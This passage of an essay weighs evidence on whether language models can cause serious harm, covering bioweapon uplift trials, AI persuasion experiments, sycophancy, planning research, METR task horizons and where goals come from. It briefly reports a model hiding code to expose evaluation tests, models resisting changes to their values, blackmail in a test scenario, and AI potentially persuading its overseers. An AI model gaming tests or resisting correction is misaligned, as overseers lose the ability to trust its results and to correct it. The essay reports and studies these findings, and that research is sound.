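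The results look very different when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison may overstate how well the novices did. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them.

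Anthropic's own tests follow the same pattern, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). In 2024, the company found no evidence that Claude made people better at basic laboratory procedures. In a later test, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude 4 models without the usual protections scored higher and made fewer important mistakes than those who had only the internet. Anthropic then strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who have a basic scientific education.

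Language models have helped novices a great deal with knowledge and plans, but at most modestly with laboratory work. Both results matter when assessing the risk. A real attack also requires laboratory work, so higher test scores don't translate directly into higher risk.

### A conversation that changes minds

Persuasive text acts on the reader directly, without any laboratory work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated the policy again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

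The researchers did what they could to help the humans win. They offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the most persuasive of the selected and professional persuaders, and let a group of elite debaters, including four world champions, choose the policies. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed opinions relative to the control group.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift (points out of 100) |
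|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the policies | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Four days' notice and three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
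| AI models | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 13 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. Even so, none of the 275 individual humans in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down to human speed and shortened its messages, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the shift in opinion very well, whether or not the claims were true. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied. Persuading people this way doesn't require the model to plan the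 conversation several moves ahead, and in this case people had supplied both the aim and the strategy.

In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

These effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. The participants were also people who take paid surveys online, and a campaign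 would find it much harder to get uninterested voters to read long messages for 14 minutes.

Giving 21 pence to a good cause is harmless, but a fraudster could use the same kind of conversation to collect money for an invented charity. Even if the effect later faded, the victim would already have sent the money. Losing one's savings is serious harm on the lower scale that Grey and Segerie use, though it falls far short of what OpenAI calls severe. Given how well these models get strangers to give small sums, it seems hard to deny that a text predictor can contribute to serious harm to an individual. The experiments don't show how often such harm happens or how large a sum a model could obtain.

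### Whether the information was available anyway

A common reply is that people could have found the same information elsewhere. In *A different shade of grey*, a response to the molecule study, von Csefalvay (2022) argued that the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons is unreasonable because the world already has plenty of them. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about instructions for creating pathogens.

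If this objection is right, the models give attackers no uplift. The laboratory trial and the computer tests both compared models with the open internet. In the laboratory, novices did about as well with the internet as with mid-2025 models, so the objection holds up fairly well there. It fails badly on the computer tasks, where Zhang and colleagues' control group could search the same internet for hours and was still far less accurate than the group with models. Information online is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to search for or can't tell which of two answers is right.

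Extra harm also depends on how many people try, which these trials hold fixed. If a chatbot makes a difficult project look manageable, more people may start, which could raise the total harm even if each person's chance of success stays the same. Nobody has measured this effect for weapons, and it could be close to zero.

A rise in skill does not automatically produce an equal rise in harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that models made novices five times as successful. This is only a judgement, but it makes sense that the risk would rise less than novices' success, because many other things have to go right for an attacker and some attackers are not novices.

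The objection is harder to sustain for people who already have skills. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, citing an article in *The Guardian*, reports that experts see a more immediate risk in organizations that already have the resources for biological weapons. Filippa Lentzos, a co-author of the molecule study, says there that AI amplifies such people's expertise and does not replace it. Experts are also better able to notice wrong advice. The trial with novices can't show how much an expert gains, and the METR researcher expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run.

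For some kinds of text, it doesn't matter what information is already available. A persuasive conversation can't be looked up. Its nearest substitute is a human persuader, and Hackenburg and colleagues compared the AI with skilled ones. A new molecule or genome did not exist until a model generated it, although an attacker may not need a new weapon when old ones will do.

The objection also concerns what a restriction would achieve, which is a narrower question than whether something is dangerous. Cyanide is just as poisonous when it is easy to obtain. Availability does affect how much a restriction would help, and here current evidence favours a modest estimate of the biological risk from chatbots. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, calls their net effect on today's risk "relatively limited", according to Enikos's Greek account of a *New York Times* analysis.

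### Whether further training is to blame

The biology and persuasion experiments tested chatbots that developers had trained well beyond the base-model stage, not mere text predictors. This limits the experiments as evidence against the original claim, since a base model might not even answer a novice's question.

The original claim was that a language model is not dangerous until it has planning, tools or goals. Further training makes a model more useful, but it adds none of these unless it creates planning or goals inside the model. Someone who now attributes the danger to this training has replaced the original claim with a different one. People who say that ChatGPT just predicts the next word are also talking about the product they use, which includes all of its training.

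Models trained on biological data provide a cleaner test. A genome language model learns patterns in long DNA sequences, much as a base model learns patterns in prose, and it does not converse with anyone. In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organization, reported on genomes that such models had helped design. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, 16 of the designs became working viruses that infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria.

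These viruses attack bacteria, so the result is not an example of harm. But unlike in the molecule study, people made what the models had proposed, and it worked. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* notes the concern that similar approaches could work for small viruses with pandemic potential. The people who built the 16 viruses had expert knowledge and a laboratory, and an attacker would need both. But the models contributed by predicting sequences, which did not require planning an experiment or having the goal of creating a virus. According to the *New York Times* analysis that Enikos reports, this newer kind of model is more dangerous than today's chatbots.

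### Whether the person is the dangerous party

A scam or a biological attack needs a person to carry it out, and in some cases the model may be only that person's instrument. Police in India investigated an alleged plot in 2025 in which a doctor and others reportedly used chatbots and AI search tools to ask about the poison ricin. Digi24 reports that it is unclear whether the answers contributed anything. If they didn't, the danger came entirely from the people.

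Yet blame and danger are separate matters. We blame the person who fires a gun, but we still lock the gun away because that person is less dangerous without it. Uplift trials measure this kind of difference by comparing similar people with and without a model. In the charity experiment, the AI raised the average gift by about three times as much as the canvassers did. Both had the same aim, so intention can't explain why the AI was more effective.

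Many defenders would accept this and fall back on the moderate claim that a text predictor does no serious harm unless someone misuses it. Testing that claim requires looking at users who mean no harm, and the laboratory trial suggests how a model could harm them. The models gave confident but wrong advice and the novices acted on it, which wasted time and made them worse at producing a virus. A model with the same fault would be a poor adviser to someone asking in good faith about a medicine, and its advice could cause accidental harm.

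Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user, gives more direct evidence. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study, compared 11 leading models with humans. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. (If people endorsed 40 out of 100 actions, the models would endorse about 60.) In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people were less willing to take responsibility and to repair relations with others after a single conversation with a sycophantic model.

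Nobody in these experiments was misusing the model. The participants had no tools to connect to it, and it didn't need a goal of its own to leave them worse off. Reward training may well make the problem worse, since people who score replies may prefer to hear that they are right. But in this case the training has its effect entirely through the model's words, without making the model act in the world.

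The harm that Cheng and colleagues measured is real but mild. They recorded what people said they were willing to do, such as apologize after an argument. Their experiments concern the general population, though they note that earlier research had already linked sycophancy to risks for people who are vulnerable to manipulation or delusion. For someone who is losing touch with reality, agreement from a chatbot could plausibly lead to much worse harm. No ethics committee would approve an experiment to test this, so evidence about the worst outcomes has to come from individual cases, in which a court or an investigator can read the conversations and examine what else was happening in the person's life.

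The moderate claim is therefore wrong if it means that a well-intentioned user comes to no harm at all, but the experiments leave open whether that harm is serious. The strongest claim, that serious harm of any kind is impossible, is much harder to defend. It was usually justified on the grounds that a text predictor lacks the components of an agent, but the models in these studies produced useful designs and better plans, and changed people's minds, while people supplied whatever was missing. Anyone who still believes that mass-casualty harm is impossible needs a different argument, such as the difficulty of laboratory work, which may shrink as models give better advice.

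None of these cases refutes the most modest claim, that a text predictor won't cause a loss of control. The chemists could stop the program, the novices could ignore the advice and the participants could close the chat. Persuasion is the only way text alone might affect control, because people have to decide whether to shut a system down. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI system with aims its developers didn't intend could try to influence the people who check it. Their experiments show how persuasive a model can be when researchers instruct it to persuade, but give no reason to think it would start doing so unasked.

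## Planning inside and outside text prediction

Researchers can test planning more easily than goals, because a computer can check whether a plan works. Planning means choosing what to do now by predicting how it will contribute to a later result. AI researchers often use a narrower definition, in which a plan is a sequence of actions that turns a starting situation into a desired one. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a package in Paris that has to reach London. The plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it.

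A language model could produce a plan without doing any planning. If it was trained on thousands of recipes, it could repeat one, just as a person can read out a cake recipe without having planned anything. A sensible-looking plan is therefore weak evidence that a model can plan. A good test needs problems whose answers cannot have been in the model's training data.

A system built on a language model can plan in three places. The first is the calculation of a single token, if the network computes something about later text before it selects that token. The second is reasoning that the model writes out, since each written step becomes part of its input. The third is a scaffold, in which ordinary software prompts the model for several possible steps, compares them and revises the plan. Newport's objection to the architecture applies only to the first.

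A contributor to an online forum on AI risk argued that a model's danger depends on the computation it performs, regardless of how its training is labelled. Two models might predict text equally well, for example, while one matches familiar phrases and the other works out where the writer is heading. Some people look instead at how a model was trained. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, seems like a planner because its training rewarded winning, whereas a language model learned to predict text. The contributor argued that this contrast is shallower than it looks. If the only moves in a game were tokens, and a program earned a reward whenever it guessed the next token of a document, reward training would produce a text predictor. Many tasks, including choosing a chess move, can also be recast as predicting a token.

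Like Scott Alexander's, this argument shows only what a predictor could be doing. To find out what a particular model does, somebody has to examine its internals.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, as it wrote rhyming couplets. They gave it a line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model improvised each word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, which would be enough to produce this line.

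The method builds a simplified copy of the network out of "features", patterns of activity that people can roughly label, such as one for a particular word. At the line break, before the model had begun the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The "rabbit" features then helped produce the word "like", three words before the rhyme.

An active feature might have no effect, so the researchers changed the features in the real model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also took 25 other poems and added the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the added word, often rebuilding the whole line to lead up to it. A line that originally ended with "the peaceful night" became one about a meadow's "verdant green". In the carrot poem, making the same change at any token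 other than the line break had no effect on the last word.

This fits the definition of planning, because the model chose "like" partly because it would help make a rhyme that the model had not yet written. But the plan covers only one short line. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku has also had further training, so the study cannot show that a base model would do the same. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe the Claude study as qualitative and propose much simpler tests, which they apply to rhymes and question answering. These tests should make it easier to check many models.

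### Chess without search

Chess is a harder test of what a network can do in one pass. Chess programs traditionally search through possible moves, replies and replies to those replies, then choose the move that leads to the best outcome. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a network could play without searching.

Researchers took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate from a line of text describing the position and the move. To play, software runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. The network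 isn't given the positions that might follow.

The largest version reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also found every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. It could not have memorized the answers, because almost every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

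It did less well against other chess programs. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included two of them, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search. The ratings below come from that tournament, so they are not comparable with the rating against humans.

| Program | Rating with search | Rating without search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 2470 | 1992 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2858 | 2418 |
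| Stockfish 16 (the version that supplied the training data) | 2711 | not tested |
| The largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | none | 2299 |

The usual formula for chess ratings gives the weaker player an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. The transformer is rated 412 points below Stockfish, so it should score about 9 points in 100 games against Stockfish. Switching on search adds between 440 and 480 rating points for AlphaZero and Leela.

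The transformer may plan internally, or strong chess may not require planning. Its results are compatible with both. A network might learn to look a few moves ahead inside a single pass, and the Anthropic researchers cite earlier evidence of planning in networks that play games. Or it might learn to judge a position without looking ahead, as a strong player does when there is no time to calculate. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a drawn game in which Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and evaluated its position as easily winning, but Leela, guided by a transformer, had built a fortress that Stockfish could not break. Leela was searching too, so the game shows only that good judgement can sometimes make up for a great deal of search.

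To decide between these explanations, researchers have to trace the calculation, as they did with the rhymes. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) does this with BT4, a network from the Leela project. BT4 chose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers, which allows only 15 rounds of calculation. It won all five games against a human rated above 2100. The researchers also gave it puzzles that require checkmate in one to five moves. Success on the longer puzzles would suggest look-ahead, but a network might also solve them by recognizing the pattern of a mate in five.

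The chess result also depends on earlier planning. Stockfish searched for the equivalent of 8,864 days to produce the training data, and the transformer learned to approximate the results. Strong play therefore doesn't require explicit search to choose each move, at least if another program has already done a lot of it. This makes a model's lack of planning less reassuring, because the model can get some of the benefits of planning from its training data. It makes no difference to the opponent whether the network looks ahead or recognizes a pattern. The distinction matters more in unfamiliar situations, where recognition may fail and look-ahead could still find a good move.

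Language models have had much less success at chess when they reason in words. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), as of April 2026 no language model was known to have reached competition level that way. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an old OpenAI model that only continued the record of a game, had an estimated rating of around 1700. So a model may plan well in one of the three places and poorly in another.

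### Stacking blocks

Most of the debate over whether language models can plan has been about plans they write out. Kambhampati, who saw no "principled reasoning" in these models, helped create PlanBench, a set of planning problems whose answers software can check. Its best-known problems are about stacking blocks.

A small example, adapted from a prompt in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), has four blocks. Block 1 is on block 4, which is on block 2, and block 3 is alone on the table. The model has to get block 2 onto block 1 and block 4 onto block 3, moving one block at a time. It can do this by putting block 1 on the table, then block 4 on block 3, then block 2 on block 1. The first move achieves neither part of the goal, but block 1 has to move before either part can be achieved because blocks 4 and 2 are underneath it, so a model that only takes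 steps that look like progress gets stuck.

*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) describes several ways PlanBench can present a problem: in plain English, with or without a solved example, with instructions to track the position of the blocks after every step, or in a formal planning language. Some versions disguise the problem by replacing the names of the actions and objects. This removes the cues used by a program that relies on having read about blocks, but does not affect a program that follows the rules.

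The early results supported Kambhampati. Language models failed at simple problems, and some solved none of the disguised ones. This was good evidence that those models mostly imitated what plans look like, but it is now out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested four sets of PlanBench problems, two of them disguised, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% without help. Smaller or older models, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved about three quarters.

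PlanBench has also become so easy that it no longer distinguishes the best models. According to Corrêa and colleagues, its block problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps. They created 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks and solutions of more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

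| Program | Solved, out of 360 | Solved with names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

In its written reasoning, Gemini consistently identified four of the eight kinds of problem despite the disguise, for example by working out that one puzzle was the box-pushing game Sokoban. A defender of the old view could attribute its success on those four to memory. But on the four kinds it never identified, Gemini solved only seven fewer problems in total when they were disguised, which is hard to explain by memory.

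A better objection is that some of these problems need little foresight. In the block problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from scratch. This always works, and it avoids working out which blocks could stay where they are. On Sokoban, where a careless push can make the puzzle impossible, Gemini solved 15 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any plan that worked, whatever its length. Conventional programs are still far better at finding the shortest plan, and often need only seconds on one ordinary processor.

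Still, some language models can now plan. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement in planning from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 mainly to training on problems that require reasoning. Such training seems to make a model better at writing the intermediate steps that lead to a solution. Gemini wrote more of these steps on disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

### Planning in a scaffold

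A scaffold can add planning to a model that does little of its own. It can ask the model for several possible next steps, have it predict where each would lead, and continue from the most promising one, whereas plain written reasoning commits to a single line of thought. *PlanU* (2025) compared methods of this kind on block-stacking problems with three small language models, and all the searching scaffolds beat plain written reasoning. Its own method also outperformed the others with larger models, including GPT-4.1.

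The gain from a scaffold depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* put models inside a scaffold that works with PDDL, a formal planning language. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the four sets with the scaffold and did much worse alone. GPT-5 mini improved from about 77% to 92%. Gemini 3 Flash was already near the top and gained almost nothing.

So a test of a model without a scaffold may underestimate what a system built on that model can do. Anyone who can write ordinary software can put a model in a scaffold of this kind, and conventional planning programs have existed for decades.

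### How long a task can be

Stacking blocks is a tidy problem, and most real work isn't. METR tries to measure how well AI systems handle longer pieces of work. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the time that a skilled person needs for it. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and times them, then runs each AI system on the same tasks, usually six times. The probability of success falls as tasks get longer, roughly along the curve

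P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, k describes how steeply success falls, and h is the 50% time horizon. At t = h, the formula gives one half. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the system should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. The system itself usually finishes much faster.

Each task used to measure METR's time horizon has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program in which every repair reveals a new fault. The system has to keep track of what it has tried and adjust its next steps, so the time horizon is some evidence of its ability to plan. But METR tests models inside scaffolds that give them tools, so the result can't show whether the planning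 happens in the model or the scaffold.

The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. It grew more than 270-fold, or about eight doublings, in a little over three years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024.

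METR warned that horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using at the time. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the collection has few very long tasks, and that METR had to guess how long a person would take on many of those. The best models also solve nearly all the tasks, so few remain that could show where their limit lies. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that David Rein, also at METR, stressed that its warnings about noise are not exaggerated.

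Cheating also makes the measured horizon harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same scaffold. In one case, it hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the tests it would have to pass. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, but finding an unexpected way to get a high score can also take some planning.

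METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, but they fit the earlier trend. Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

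Critics think the horizon is misleading about ordinary work. Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%.

Records from inside AI companies support the critics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents doing this real work reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. METR's scale would predict 80% success on tasks more than 30 times as long.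 Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes professionals who are new to the project, and they may need up to ten times as long as someone who knows it. The rest suggests that systems plan much better when the task is clearly stated and success is easy to check.

### Why small errors matter in long tasks

Long tasks are hard even for a system that is good at each step. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole, then

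P(all steps succeed) = p^n

With 20 independent steps at 95% each, the chance of finishing is 0.95^20, or 36%. At 99% each, it is 82%.

| Success at each step | All of 20 steps | All of 100 steps | Number of steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | about 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | about 693 |

The last column helps explain why horizons can grow so quickly. Raising per-step reliability by four points, from 95% to 99%, cuts errors to a fifth and makes the feasible task about five times as long. This also fits the observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

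The calculation assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. Suppose that the system notices a failed step with probability c and tries it once more, with the same chance of success as before. The chance of getting through a step becomes

p + (1 − p) × c × p

A system that has a 95% chance of succeeding at each step on the first try reaches 98.8% if it catches 80% of its failures and retries those steps once, with the same chance of success. Its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 79%, although it is no better at any step on the first try. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

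Correction works only if the system can recognize the mistake and undo it. It works well in software, where a program that fails its tests produces an error message and the system can change the code, but an email sent to the wrong person can't be taken back. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that few of METR's tasks punish a single mistake, so a long horizon on them may not carry over to work where a mistake can't be undone. Errors also aren't really independent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, has mixed results on another third, and always fails at about a third, where trying again is little use.

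Reliability matters differently for misuse, accidents and loss of control. Someone who wants to misuse a system can often try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 36% chance of success and the attempts are independent, three attempts give a 74% chance of at least one success. Marcus's complaint about the 50% bar is a good reason not to trust an agent with one's business, but it is little reassurance against an attacker who loses little by failing. With accidents, unreliability is the danger, because the agent may carry out a bad step before anyone notices. For loss of control, the most worrying ability is error correction, because a system that can recover from its own mistakes may also be able to get past an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose.

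### Whether planning is separate from prediction

Planning and text prediction can each exist without the other. Scorpion Maidu is a planning program that doesn't predict text. GPT-3.5 predicted text fluently but solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' planning problems.

The evidence is against the stronger separation the doubters need, in which planning is an extra part that engineers must add to a text predictor. Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared its rhymes while computing single tokens, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote out plans hundreds of steps long without tools or a search scaffold. Planning also depends on prediction, because choosing a step for its later result requires some forecast of what the step will do. Training a model to predict therefore gives it part of what planning needs, though a model may forecast well and still choose badly.

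Defenders can still argue that a base model plans very little, because the models that plan well have all had further training, much of it on rewards. None of these studies tested that claim properly. It may be right, but it offers no reassurance about the products people use.

So researchers have to test whether a system can plan, for each model and each scaffold, because the phrase "next-word prediction" doesn't settle the question. These tests don't show what a system would plan for, since a person chose the aim in each one, whether it was a rhyme, a checkmate or a working program. Carlsmith's argument about a takeover concerns systems that plan in pursuit of their own objectives, so evidence that a system can plan is not enough to support it.

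## Persistent goals

To predict what a system would plan for when nobody gives it an aim, or after it achieves one, we need to know where its goals come from and how long they last. A goal can be in the prompt, in a character the model imitates, in a file a scaffold keeps, or in the model's weights.

### Four places for a goal

The simplest goal is a sentence in a prompt, such as "find me the cheapest flight to Lisbon". It affects the output only while the software includes it in the model's input.

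A goal can also come from a character in the text, which is less obvious. If a story introduces a con man who wants a widow's savings, a good continuation has him try to get them, even though nobody has asked the model to steal anything. Newport explains the blackmail in Anthropic's test this way. The con man's goal shapes the text as long as the text is about him, but it does not carry over to a new conversation.

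A scaffold can keep a goal for much longer. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe Smallville, a simulated town whose residents were agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Researchers gave each resident a backstory with an occupation, relationships and goals. Software recorded what the resident observed, and each day it sent the important entries to the model to generate a plan. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking his neighbours for their votes. His goal was stored in a file, so it could last as long as the file did, even if the software switched to a different model.

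A goal learned in training is stored in the weights, so it is present in every conversation and nobody can read it directly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite an experiment in which researchers trained a small program to find the cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the upper right corner during training, and the program learned to go to that corner, wherever the cheese was later. It is less clear what goals language models have learned. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, point to an experiment in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without any instruction in the prompt to do so.

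People who say that a language model has no goals of its own usually mean that training has not given it any. They can still accept that prompts, characters and files obviously contain goals.

### Two tests for having a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, in which you treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and work out what such an agent would do. If this predicts the system's behaviour well, you are justified in saying it has those desires, whatever is going on inside it. Arike and colleagues use this stance, measuring what agents do and making no claims about their inner states.

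Other researchers look inside the network for a state that represents the goal and influences what the system does. A simple method is to use a probe, a small program trained to recover a fact, such as a target's location, from the network's internal numbers.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees does surprisingly well on both tests. Saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees predicts when the heating will come on, but so does saying that it switches the heating on below 20, so "wants" adds nothing. If somebody opens a window, the thermostat keeps the heating on but does nothing about the window. Yet the position of the dial represents the target and controls the heating, so an inner representation of a goal is not enough to make something worrying.

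It is useful to describe a chess program as having the goal of winning, because people who can't predict its moves can still predict that it will beat them. A conventional program also passes the inner test, because its code specifies what counts as winning. The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained is harder to classify, because ordinary software picks the move that the network rates highest. If a programmer changed that software to pick the lowest-rated move, the system would play to lose with the same network. The goal therefore belongs to the whole system rather than to the network alone.

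A chatbot's goals depend on its instructions. Within one conversation, assuming that it is trying to do what the user asked predicts a good deal of its behaviour. Across conversations, only general predictions hold up, such as that it will try to be helpful. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signs of a goal. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to find its way to a goal square in a grid with walls. Using probes, they recovered from the network a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map.

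The model also behaved in a goal-directed way, but it was easily distracted. When a locked door blocked the route, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. These results come from one model on one kind of puzzle. Having a map that shows the goal square is also not quite the same as wanting to reach it, since a model told to avoid the square would need the same map.

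In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that either the behavioural test or the test of inner states measures something objective. Their example is a maze with a mouse that may or may not want cheese. If the maze contains no cheese, random wandering fits that goal as well as any other route. If the mouse runs to the cheese, its behaviour may fit wanting this piece, wanting any cheese, or just wanting to stop being hungry. A test of inner states has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which goal a given state represents.

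Probably no test can show that an agent has one particular goal and no other. For most questions about danger, this matters little. If an agent keeps getting around a server's access controls, its operators have a problem however its goal is described. The exact goal matters more when conditions change. A mouse that wants a particular piece of cheese will behave differently in a kitchen with other food from a mouse that is simply hungry. Behaviour is also weak evidence if a system might act well only because it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues give this as a reason to examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour.

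### Christiano's five routes

Someone on an internet forum asked why a program that outputs text would start trying to achieve things in the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied with five ways it might. The examples and the last column of the table are not his.

| Route | Example | Common now? |
|---|---|---|
| The model imitates an agent | A chatbot writes the part of a helpful assistant | Yes |
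| Someone asks the model which actions would have led to a given result | The model completes "The flat sold on Friday because on Monday the owner…" | People often ask for plans, but the formal method seems to be mainly for research |
| The model learns goal-directed thinking because it improves prediction, and the habit spreads to other things | A model that learned to steer its own reasoning starts to steer the conversation | Nobody does this on purpose |
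| Developers train the model on rewards | The model earns a reward if its code passes the tests | Yes |
| Software has the model predict the results of many actions and picks the best | A scaffold compares several next moves in a block-stacking problem | Simpler loops are common |

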